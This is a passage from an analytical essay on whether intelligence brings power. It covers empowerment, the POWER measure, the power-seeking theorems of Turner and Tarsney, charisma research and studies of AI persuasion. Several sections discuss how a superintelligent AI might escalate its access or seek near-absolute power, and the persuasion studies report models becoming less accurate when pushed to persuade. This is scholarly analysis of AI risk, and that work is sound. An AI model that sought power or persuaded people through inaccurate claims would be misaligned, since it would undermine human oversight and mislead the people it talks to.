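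Wyeth suspects that an AI far more intelligent than everyone around it could make an enormous jump, perhaps by inventing microscopic machines and taking over the surface of the planet. But he isn't sure that any individual has done anything so fast and drastic since people began to share out resources by privilege. When humans overtook chimpanzees, no bank accounts or passwords stood in their way. He thinks escalation may get harder as people put more of the world behind locks, or easier because more of those locks will be badly made.

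Patel complains that games such as Diplomacy and Go give people the wrong intuitions about power, because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In Wyeth's terms, nobody starts a game of Go already holding keys. He thinks world leaders may have the opposite bias. They know keyholder power better than anyone and have rarely seen sudden escalation, which may be why it is hard to persuade them that a superintelligence could manage it.

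A reputation for being good at gaining privileges can also make others less willing to grant them. Wyeth notes that voters often don't want a schemer as leader, because they can more easily check that someone with steady, simple principles will serve them.

### A force towards more futures

Physicists and computer scientists have tried to put numbers on a related idea, that intelligent behaviour keeps many futures open. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, started from entropy, which measures how many arrangements are open to a system and how evenly probability spreads across them. They applied it to whole futures instead of momentary arrangements, and imagined a force that pushes a system towards positions with more varied futures:

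F(X₀, τ) = T_c · ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X₀

- **X₀** is the system's present state.
- **τ** is the horizon, or how far ahead the futures run.
- **S_c** is the *causal path entropy*. For each path the system might take within the horizon, multiply its probability by the logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign (there is also a physical constant). If only one path is possible, the entropy is zero. Four equally likely paths give more than two do.
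- **∇** picks out the direction in which S_c rises fastest.
- **T_c** is the strength of the force.

They simulated four simple systems. A particle in a box moved to the middle, the point farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and balanced it there, from where it could easily swing the pole to any other angle. In a puzzle modelled on experiments with chimpanzees and crows, a disk too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disk into it, which freed a third disk stuck inside. In the last system, two disks in separate compartments lined up and pulled down together on both ends of a string, which brought an object within reach.

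Strength and foresight are separate quantities in this model. Interesting behaviour appeared when the force had enough energy to overcome the system's own dynamics and the horizon was longer than the time those dynamics take. The cart needs enough force to lift the pole, and it must look ahead at least as long as the pole takes to swing through half a circle. A cart with perfect foresight and a weak motor would presumably leave the pole hanging, because even in this simple model, seeing more of the future doesn't help an agent that can't act on it.

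Kappen's *Comment* (2013) disputes the mathematics. If time runs in steps and the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its kicks, wherever the path begins. The entropy therefore has no slope and produces no force, so Kappen concludes that the theory can't explain the behaviour in the examples. Wissner-Gross and Freer do confine their systems to a bounded region and give zero probability to paths that leave it. The boundary might supply a slope, but it's less obvious how it would stand a pole upright.

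The simulated disks also have no intelligence of their own, since the computer running the simulation calculates their futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could sample imagined futures from a learned model of the world. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents of this type, which estimate the path entropy around them, build a map of it and move toward where it is higher. If such an agent is intelligent, its intelligence lies in building the map, and S_c is only the quantity being mapped.

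Having many possible futures is also different from having many choices, since a leaf in a gale could end up almost anywhere but can't choose where.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that leaves the leaf out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. *Empowerment* is a measure of this preparedness:

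empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between them, or how much someone could learn about the action from the result. The maximum runs over every possible way of choosing actions. Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a channel, the most information that can reliably be sent through it. We can picture an agent as sending messages to its future self by changing the world, and the leaf has zero empowerment because it sends none.

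If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach 8 states has 3 bits of empowerment, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a tool that doubles the number of reachable states adds one bit. An agent that can reach only 1 state has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to being dead. Noise and an inability to perceive the results of actions both reduce empowerment.

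The measure applies to almost anything. Klyubin and his co-authors gave the examples of money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. But the results depend heavily on what counts as a different state. A man in a room with ten light switches can make 1,024 patterns, which gives him 10 bits, while a president who can choose only between war and peace has 1 bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for this by adding a sensor that picks out the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. A sensor that ignores light switches puts the president ahead, but someone has to choose what the sensor ignores.

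### POWER

Alexander Turner and colleagues, who study AI safety, added goals to the measure in 2021 without choosing a particular one. Their measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given position if it chose perfectly, averaged over many possible goals. A goal here is a *reward function*, a rule that gives every state a score. Turner and colleagues leave out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and rescale the rest so that a long future doesn't automatically score higher than a short one.

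Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of *n* states, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An optimal agent chooses the state with the highest reward. That reward is below some value *x* only if all *n* rewards are, which has probability *xⁿ*, so its average is *n*/(*n* + 1). POWER is this average, so it is 0.5 with one available state and 0.75 with three.

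| States the agent can settle in | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

The two measures rank these positions in the same order, but the gaps between positions differ. Going from 8 states to 1,024 more than triples empowerment but raises POWER by only about an eighth, because the best of eight states is already good under most reward functions. The numbers in the last column would change under other assumptions about how rewards are distributed.

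### Measures of the seat and measures of the sitter

Empowerment and POWER both describe an agent's position, not its mind. Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment assumes a controller free to choose any action, whatever the agent would actually do. POWER assumes perfect choices. A toddler and a grandmaster in the same chess position therefore have the same empowerment and the same POWER. In terms of *P*(*i*, *r*), POWER is roughly what *P* would be if intelligence, *i*, were as high as possible, so it varies only with *r*, the rest of what the agent starts with.

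Both measures are therefore poor definitions of intelligence, but they are useful for describing what an agent might gain through intelligence. An agent that moves itself from a 1-bit to a 3-bit position has gained options, and one can then ask how.

Empowerment does depend a little on an agent's mind, through what the agent knows. Suppose a panel has two buttons and one lamp. On half of all panels the left button turns the lamp on and the right one turns it off, and on the rest the wiring is reversed. If someone can't tell which panel she has, either button is as likely to leave the lamp on as off, so her empowerment is zero. If she works out the wiring, it rises to 1 bit, though the panel hasn't changed. Salge and colleagues report a general proof that an agent that can recognise its situation has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that can't. This is the clearest formal case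 of intelligence adding to power without any new resource, but it requires that the agent already have actions that can affect the outcome.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure of how well a person can reach the goals she might have. For each goal, the measure takes the probability that she would reach it if she tried, given how she actually acts. It then raises each probability to a power greater than one, so that reliable success counts for more, adds the results and takes the logarithm.

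If a drinks machine has four buttons for four drinks, its user has 2 bits of empowerment. A second measure uses the squared probability that she gets the drink she wants. If she succeeds 90 per cent of the time, whichever drink she wants, she scores log₂(4 × 0.81), or about 1.7 bits. If she succeeds half the time, she scores log₂(4 × 0.25), which is zero. If someone swaps the labels so that each is wrong, a customer who trusts them never gets what he wants. His score falls to minus infinity, but his empowerment is still 2 bits because the buttons still produce four different drinks. A more intelligent customer would notice the problem after a drink or two and start pressing the right buttons, which would raise his score.

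Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that one measure can be large while the other is zero. In their simulations of random environments, the measures correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. But the newer measure still combines the person's contribution with the machine's, so an unintelligent person using an excellent machine can score higher than a very intelligent person using a broken one. Isolating the person's contribution requires comparing different people on the same machine.

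### Testing the definition on four people

A definition of intelligence as the ability to gain options must therefore count only gains that neither starting holdings nor luck can explain. One way to write it is:

gain = (average power this agent reaches from a given start) − (average power an ordinary agent reaches from the same start)

The averages are over many imagined repetitions, so that luck cancels out. Nobody can live the same life twice, so in practice we have to estimate the averages from similar people or from how often the agent repeats the feat.

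**The heir** had £100 million at 21 and has £150 million at 31. If he had left the money in a fund earning 5 per cent a year, he would have about £163 million, so his gain is negative even though he is very powerful.

The lottery winner turned a £2 ticket into £10 million. Anyone could have bought the ticket, and over many repetitions she would do no better than any other buyer, so her gain is zero. Yet she has far more empowerment than before, so a change in empowerment can't be the definition by itself.

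The burglar fits Wyeth's idea most closely, since he gets through locks that people made to keep him out. Getting into one house proves little, but getting into two hundred in a row would be hard to put down to luck. Yet he may end up with less power than an honest locksmith, because victims change their locks and judges send burglars to prison. He might also be good only with locks, so to measure his intelligence in the broad sense, we have to test him from many different starting points, including some where there are no locks to open.

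**The self-made ruler** has the largest apparent gain, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Suppose 1,024 ambitious men decide who will rule by tossing coins, with the losers dropping out each round. One man will win ten tosses in a row by luck, and his biographers will probably find other reasons for his success. Stalin's rise surely took more than luck, but it would be better evidence of skill if he had repeatedly lost everything and regained it. Others also grant such a ruler many of his privileges, so some of his gain may be due to charm or menace.

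Averaging over many starting points brings the definition back close to Legg and Hutter's, with access as the reward, and makes "intelligence gives power" true by definition again. Wyeth's proposal is more informative as the hypothesis that people or systems who are good at learning and reasoning will also be good at escalation. This could be false, because patience, nerve or a pleasant manner may gain more access than reasoning does.

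### Being able to gain power and trying to

The burglar's score depends on his skill, not on whether he burgles. A retired locksmith who is equally skilled but has no wish to rob anybody has the same capacity for escalation.

Causal entropic forces blur this distinction, because they always move a system towards more options. On the day the paper was published, Inside Science described the theory as the opposite of the usual science-fiction plot, in which machines become intelligent and then decide to take over. In the theory, the impulse to seize control of the future comes first and intelligent behaviour grows out of it. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute called the paper "provocative".

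This seems too narrow an account of intelligence. Salge and colleagues admit that a program that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal in a position with few options. Similarly, a water engineer who cared only about keeping her options open would never commit to digging up a particular street.

Agents with other goals may still want options as a means to those goals. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a program for Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. Once it could take the number of available moves into account, the program learned to increase its own choices and reduce its opponent's, because having more moves helps a player win. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea, best known from Bostrom's work, that some things, with power the obvious candidate, are useful for so many final goals that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue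 them.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues tried to express this idea mathematically. Suppose a robot must turn left for a cherry or right for a choice between a banana and an apple. If we know nothing about its preferences, each fruit is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two-thirds chance that it will turn right. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, a player who goes left may run into a ghost and die, while going right leads to many possible futures. Turner and colleagues showed that for most reward functions, the best policy avoids immediate death. Later work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended these results to agents that don't choose perfectly.

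The theorems are about the proportion of goals for which the larger set of options is worth choosing. They don't show that more intelligent agents have larger sets, because they take the set as given. In the Pac-Man example, the layout of the maze determines which directions Pac-Man can go.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad, who examined several of these arguments in 2024. Thorstad concluded that they fail to establish their conclusions and do not strongly support worries about an AI catastrophe. Tarsney himself sees two weaknesses in the theorems. They assume an agent that maximises a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less, and they make detailed assumptions about the agent's surroundings. One theorem, for instance, divides the world into separate regions and has fixed rules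 for how resources in each produce more. Results that depend on such assumptions give little support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher whom Tarsney discusses, objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, then by definition it helps you pursue them. Patel makes the same complaint about intelligence.

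#### Tarsney's version

Tarsney represents a situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes, without modelling the surroundings in detail or summing rewards. Each plan an agent could follow gives every outcome some probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a *lottery*. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws them at random in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules out only indifference to everything. He also assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

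On the simplest reading of "wider", one position gives more power than another if it offers everything the other does and something extra. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the position with more options. Suppose one door leads to tea and another to a choice of tea or coffee. Half of all agents prefer coffee and take the second door. The rest prefer tea, which they can get either way, so they choose a door at random. Three quarters of all agents therefore take the second door.

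Tarsney gets a stronger result when one position expands the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, so that whatever the agent wants, it could improve on any lottery it had before. Every agent that isn't indifferent to everything will choose that position. He thinks money, energy and computing power come close to this, with some idealisation. Staying alive usually qualifies too, since a living agent can normally get the result of being dead by doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the range of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore it.

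Hardly any real choice is like that, since taking one path usually closes off another. Tarsney therefore compares positions by the size of their range of outcomes, regardless of which outcomes they include, and still gets a positive result in some cases. But he also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

A version of his proof applies to a committee hiring one of three candidates. One seat lets its holder veto a candidate, which leaves the other two with equal chances. The other seat lets its holder favour one candidate, who then has a 3/5 chance while the other two have 1/5 each. Ann dreads one candidate and would be happy with either of the others, so the veto guarantees her a good result, while the other seat gives her only a 4/5 chance of one. Bill cares only about getting his favourite, so the veto gives him a 1/2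 chance and the other seat gives him 3/5. Neither seat is simply the more powerful one, and nobody can predict which a stranger would pick without knowing whether strangers tend to be more like Ann or Bill.

Bales's point that one agent can gain power without taking it from another still holds. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that each would go along with any other's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes scarce when people want different things and won't give way. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* studies the extreme case, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, and finds that power grows scarcer as the players become more advanced. The Othello program was playing this kind of game when it learned to take away its opponent's moves.

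#### When the motive is easiest to predict

Tarsney thinks his results are most informative about agents with a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any goal, no position is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. He expects the theorems to predict much less in a world more like today's, where even the most powerful people fall far short of absolute power and trying to gain power has significant downsides.

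Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and that trying for absolute power would bring the best if it succeeded and the worst if it failed. If behaving peacefully is worth 0.6 to the agent, it should try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If behaving peacefully is worth 0.95, the chance has to be above 95 per cent. An agent that is certain to succeed should try in both cases. So the more capable the agent, the less its particular goals matter in predicting whether it will try for absolute power.

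Tarsney doesn't claim that developers will produce agents with random goals. Developers might train their systems to dislike seeking power, or to have goals that other people would be glad to see achieved. Tarsney also leaves open how much an agent would risk for power when its chances are poor. His theorems, like Turner's, assume that certain paths are already open to the agent. A theorem about an agent's motives can't show whether greater intelligence would give it the capacity to gain near-absolute power.

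## Whether charisma is a part of intelligence

Gaining power over other people requires getting them to cooperate, and charisma, the ability to attract, persuade and inspire others, helps greatly with that. Suppose a likeable candidate beats a cleverer one in an election. If charisma is separate from intelligence, the result counts against the idea that intelligence brings power, but if charisma is part of intelligence, the winner may have been the more intelligent candidate in the way that mattered.

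### The kidney argument

Yudkowsky has long objected to people who say that success takes charisma as well as intelligence. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares answer that charisma "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys". It comes from the brain, as book learning does, although much of what makes someone charismatic isn't under conscious control. Written out, the argument goes like this:

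1. Processes in the brain produce charisma.
2. Whatever processes in the brain produce is part of intelligence.
3. So charisma is part of intelligence.

Yudkowsky leaves unstated the second premise, that everything that takes place in the brain is intelligence. A reader of an earlier version noticed it and asked whether it was true. It isn't, since the brain also produces hunger, stage fright and epileptic seizures. The hypothalamus, a part of the brain, controls the release of growth hormone, so the premise also implies that a person's height is partly intelligence.

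The best reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares meant intelligence in the broad sense, as their comparison of humans with mice shows. The second premise then becomes "whatever human brains can do and mouse brains can't is part of intelligence". Hunger and seizures don't count, because mice have both, but moving a crowd to tears does. This saves the argument, but only by making its conclusion true by definition. It also makes some odd things part of intelligence, such as nostalgia.

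What a process does is a better test of whether it counts as intelligence than which organ it happens in. The parts of charisma that consist of choosing well, such as knowing what to say to whom, belong to intelligence in the broad sense. A beautiful face doesn't, because it would help an unintelligent person just as much.

If charisma comes partly from a brain processing information, there is no obvious reason a computer couldn't do that part too. The kidney argument is right about this, and it matters more for AI than whether we call charisma part of intelligence.

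### What charisma consists of

The water engineer who charms the council into funding her repairs draws on several skills and advantages. She notices that one councillor is frightened of losing his seat. She talks about a flooded school instead of litres per hour, and she answers a hostile question before the silence gets awkward. She has a warm voice and a pleasant face. Everyone remembers that she kept the taps running in the last drought, and she grew up three streets from the town hall.

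| Part of charisma | Where it comes from | Available to an unknown person in a text chat? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading others | Cognition | Yes, from what they write |
| Choosing words | Cognition | Yes |
| Timing | Cognition, especially speed | Partly |
| Voice and looks | The body, and skill in using it | No |
| Reputation | Other people's memories and beliefs | No |
| Being trusted as one of the group | Other people's recognition | No |

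Reading others, choosing words and timing are all cognitive, so they belong to intelligence in the broad sense. Voice and looks are only partly cognitive. An actor can learn to use his voice better, but he can't make it deeper by thinking.

Reputation and membership of the group are forms of granted power. The engineer would lose both if a false rumour spread that she took bribes, though nothing in her brain would have changed. She may have earned her reputation by being clever, but it is then an effect of her intelligence, not a part of it.

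Researchers disagree about how much charisma depends on the audience. *The Charismulator*, a study of charisma training in virtual reality, uses a definition of charisma as a kind of signalling by leaders, so it depends mostly on what the leader does. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti (2011), in *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, also define it by the leader's influence, but add that its consequences show only in the perceptions of followers, who "validate" it. They cite the view that a leader has charisma only once followers have accepted him as a symbol of their moral unity. If that is right, the first premise of the kidney argument also needs correcting, because many of the brains that produce a leader's charisma belong to other people.

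The body's contribution to charisma is harder to measure. In one study in *Charismatic Nonverbal Displays by Leaders Signal Receptivity and Formidability*, online participants viewed 29 American politicians who might have run for president in 2020, and each rated them on a single trait. Politicians who seemed receptive and those who seemed formidable scored higher on charisma, but seeming authentic made no detectable difference. Looking formidable depends partly on build (the evidence on leaders' height comes later), although posture and expression must contribute too.

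The speaker's physical presence may also matter. In one field experiment, temporary workers who heard a charismatic speech prepared about 17 per cent more envelopes for a hospital's fundraising campaign than workers who heard an ordinary one. *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* describes an attempt to repeat this with a video of the speech instead of a live speaker. Among 118 participants, paying for performance still worked but charisma had no effect. This may be because the speaker wasn't physically present, or because the sample was small.

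### Emotional skill and quick thinking

If reading others is cognitive, people who are good at it should tend to do well on other mental tests. *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 688 college students. The students had scores for five familiar abilities, including fluid reasoning, work with numbers and visual processing, and for three emotional ones: perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. One model that fitted the scores adequately placed emotional intelligence below the general factor *g*, as one broad ability among several. Its loading on *g* was 0.80. This loading works as a correlation, so squaring it shows that emotional intelligence and *g* share about 64 per cent of their variation.

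That link is strong, so even intelligence in the narrow sense goes along with some of what makes people charming. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) used different tests on 830 people and also favoured a hierarchical model. But a model with eight correlated abilities and no general factor above them also fitted MacCann and colleagues' data adequately. Tests of emotional intelligence also have right answers, like other tests, and someone can know exactly what a grieving colleague needs to hear and still say it badly.

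The psychologist William von Hippel and his colleagues suspected that charismatic people think quickly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* describes the two studies they published in 2016, with 417 participants in total. Friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted each participant was. The participants then answered 30 easy questions, such as "Name a precious gem", as fast as they could, and those in the second study also raced to find a dot or identify a pattern. Friends rated the faster participants as more charismatic, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence and personality. Speed mattered more than IQ, which surprised von Hippel.

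The Atlantic's *Quick Thinkers Seem Charismatic, Even If They’re Not That Smart* quotes the team's explanation that a quick person can consider more replies in the brief time available, cover up an unsuitable first reaction and make a well-timed joke. This is plausible, but "quick-witted" nearly describes mental speed, so the wording of the ratings may account for some of the link. Speed also did not predict other social skills, such as handling conflict or interpreting feelings.

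Von Hippel and his colleagues, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Quick Wit and a Silver Tongue*, say that mental speed is important in most conceptions of general intelligence. If they are right, the result supports using "intelligence" in the broad sense that includes charisma. It gives less reason to expect that an IQ score would predict charisma.

Romantic appeal depends even less on measured intelligence. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues measured the intelligence of 88 men and had 179 women rate short videos of them, then ran speed-dating sessions with 729 people in a second study. Measured intelligence didn't make anyone more appealing as a partner in either study, but seeming intelligent and being funny did. More intelligent people seemed somewhat more intelligent to the others, but not funnier. These results fit Hobbes's view that eloquence is power because it is "seeming prudence".

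### Teaching people to be charismatic

Antonakis and his co-authors tried to change people's charisma directly. They identified nine verbal tactics that charismatic leaders use:

- metaphors
- stories and anecdotes
- moral conviction
- saying what the group already feels
- high expectations
- confidence that people can meet them
- contrasts
- lists
- rhetorical questions

They added three nonverbal tactics: gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice. According to earlier work they cite, the verbal tactics in candidates' nomination speeches helped predict the results of American presidential elections from 1916 to 2008, even after accounting for the state of the economy. That is only 24 elections, so the finding needs some caution.

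Their first experiment involved 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company. About ten bosses, colleagues and subordinates rated each manager's charisma. The researchers chose some of the managers at random for training, which began with a five-hour workshop. The trainees watched scenes from films such as *Dead Poets Society*, wrote short speeches in pairs and got feedback on the ones they delivered. Each later had about an hour of private coaching. The trainees kept the training secret from their coworkers, who rated all the managers again three months after the workshop.

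On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained managers' average rating rose from 2.46 to 2.99. But the untrained managers' average also rose, from 2.49 to 2.88, so training added only about 0.14 points. The researchers could detect this effect only by taking each manager's earlier rating into account.

In the second experiment, 41 MBA students gave a speech, learned the tactics and gave the speech again six weeks later. The experiment had no untrained group, so the researchers used ratings of ordinary communication skills to account for the effect of practice. The Psychologist reported that speeches with more of the tactics got higher ratings for trust, competence and influence, but that beginners who overdid the tactics risked self-parody.

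Across both experiments, training raised charisma ratings by an average of 0.62 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 73rd percentile. FORRT's *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one repeat of the study, from 2026, with mixed results. The leaders used more of the tactics after training, and followers generally thought better of them for it, but not on every measure.

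A few hours of practice with metaphors presumably did not change the managers' IQs. So charisma can change while intelligence in the narrow sense stays the same, as we would expect if the two are separate sources of power. But the managers mostly learned how to choose and deliver words, and that skill is part of intelligence in the broad sense.

### Persuasion by AI systems

An AI system in a text chat has no face or voice, and it did not grow up among the people it talks to. It can therefore be used to test how much the cognitive parts of charisma can achieve without the others.

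In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 AI language models, which tried to win them over to a set position. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive chat. Chatting was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for the larger GPT-4.5.

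The techniques usually associated with charm did badly. When the researchers told models to appeal to a person's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, the models persuaded less than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the person added less than one point to its effect. Telling it to pack in facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but also made some models less accurate. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

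Models with greater general ability were somewhat more persuasive. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, using ten times as much computing in the original training was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the original training. The researchers also took a small model and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's. So developers can train for persuasion separately from general ability, as Patel's argument would suggest.

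#### Against human experts

These experiments had no human persuaders, but three experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did. Participants chatted about a policy with either a human or an AI system, assigned at random, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. The tournament players were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people in an earlier contest.

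| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift they produced (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament players | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' gap is measured within their own experiment, where the AI systems did slightly better than average. Measured this way, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching. During eight hours of coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

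The AI systems won largely by writing more. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an AI system produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI systems to about the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems' lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that a partner had made things up.

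So an AI system can persuade strangers very well without looks or standing. But the format also kept the humans from using theirs. An experienced door-to-door canvasser may depend on her smile, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more face to face. However, they cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so the format may have put the humans at only a small disadvantage.

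In a fourth experiment, people chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. People also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

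#### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people rated their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

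### From one conversation to a following

The median conversation in the opinion experiments lasted 14 minutes. At that length, one canvasser would need about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to talk to 20,000 voters. Copies of an AI system could do it in an evening if all the voters agreed to talk. But the experimenters paid people to take part, and outside an experiment most people are busy with other things. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms can use identity checks to keep AI systems from reaching the people they are meant to persuade.

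A leader also needs loyal followers, and none of these experiments measured loyalty. The participants came to think better of a policy or gave pennies to a charity, but nobody agreed to do what the AI system said next. Followers of a charismatic leader are loyal to the cause the leader represents, and in Weber's account they willingly place their destiny in the leader's hands. They may take risks or give up years for the cause, and they do so together, partly because each expects the others to. Shifting the opinions of 20,000 people separately by two points on a scale does not create that expectation.

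The participants also didn't know whom they were talking to, which matters here. In the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling a message as AI-written has not made it less persuasive, so people may not mind where an argument comes from. They may mind much more who leads them, because it is hard for a machine to be trusted as one of the group when it plainly isn't. An AI system could avoid this problem by writing speeches for a human who belongs to the group, but the followers would then be loyal to the human.

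An AI system could also talk to the same people every day for years, as friends and party organisers do. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations would keep the effects from fading or make them grow.

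## Why humans dominate other animals

Nobody persuaded gorillas to live in zoos. Charisma can't explain how humans came to control other animals, but many people who write about AI think intelligence can, and they draw a conclusion about machines from it:

1. Humans control the fate of animals much stronger than themselves.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. So an agent far more intelligent than humans would stand to them as they stand to chimpanzees.

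*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) takes the danger from AI seriously but calls an argument of this kind "suggestive, but far from airtight". It points out that our control over other species has limits. For instance, rats live in cities where people want to get rid of them. Still, a few governments could decide whether gorillas survive, and gorillas have no such power over us. The first premise is true enough, so most of the dispute is about the second.

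### Animals without claws

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with a story about evolution. Five million years ago, predators had claws and strong muscles, and their prey had shells, horns and camouflage. When one species evolved a shell, another evolved a way to crack it, and no species gained a permanent advantage. Then the soft-bodied ancestors of humans appeared, without armour, claws or venom. Their bodies couldn't produce steel or get hot enough to melt metal, and their fingers were far too big to pick up a molecule of DNA. Yet their descendants made steel, edited genes and set off nuclear explosions.

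Yudkowsky tells the story to people who think an AI system could do nothing interesting over the internet unless somebody built it a robot body. Human bodies weren't suited to making steel either. Humans learned to make it through a long series of steps, each made possible by the ones before, and an observer who looked only at their fingers would not have predicted any of them.

But nobody in this story made steel, edited genes and built a bomb alone. Yudkowsky compares our ancestors at the beginning with our species at the end, and we can't tell from this how much of the difference came from better brains and how much from what earlier people with similar brains handed down.

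### When humans became powerful

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't come from an increase in innate intelligence. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) similarly argues that the leap in human power came well after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and that it owes as much to culture as to biology.

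Chapman's "few thousand years" is too short. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) says that people left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, and reached Australia by 45,000 and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) reports the common view that prehistoric humans drove many large animals to extinction whenever they first entered an ecosystem. If so, long before people had cities or metal, they determined whether bigger animals survived.

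Boyd and colleagues say in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that have limited minds and don't learn from one another. A beaver dam or a termite mound, for example, compares quite well with a stone axe.

An advantage that builds on itself looks small for most of its history, so the delay doesn't show that intelligence was unimportant. If human know-how had doubled every 10,000 years for 200,000 years, it would have grown about a millionfold, and half of the total would have come in the last 10,000 years. An early change in the brain could have started this process. But the delay counts against the idea that better brains bring dominance quickly and by themselves.

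### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

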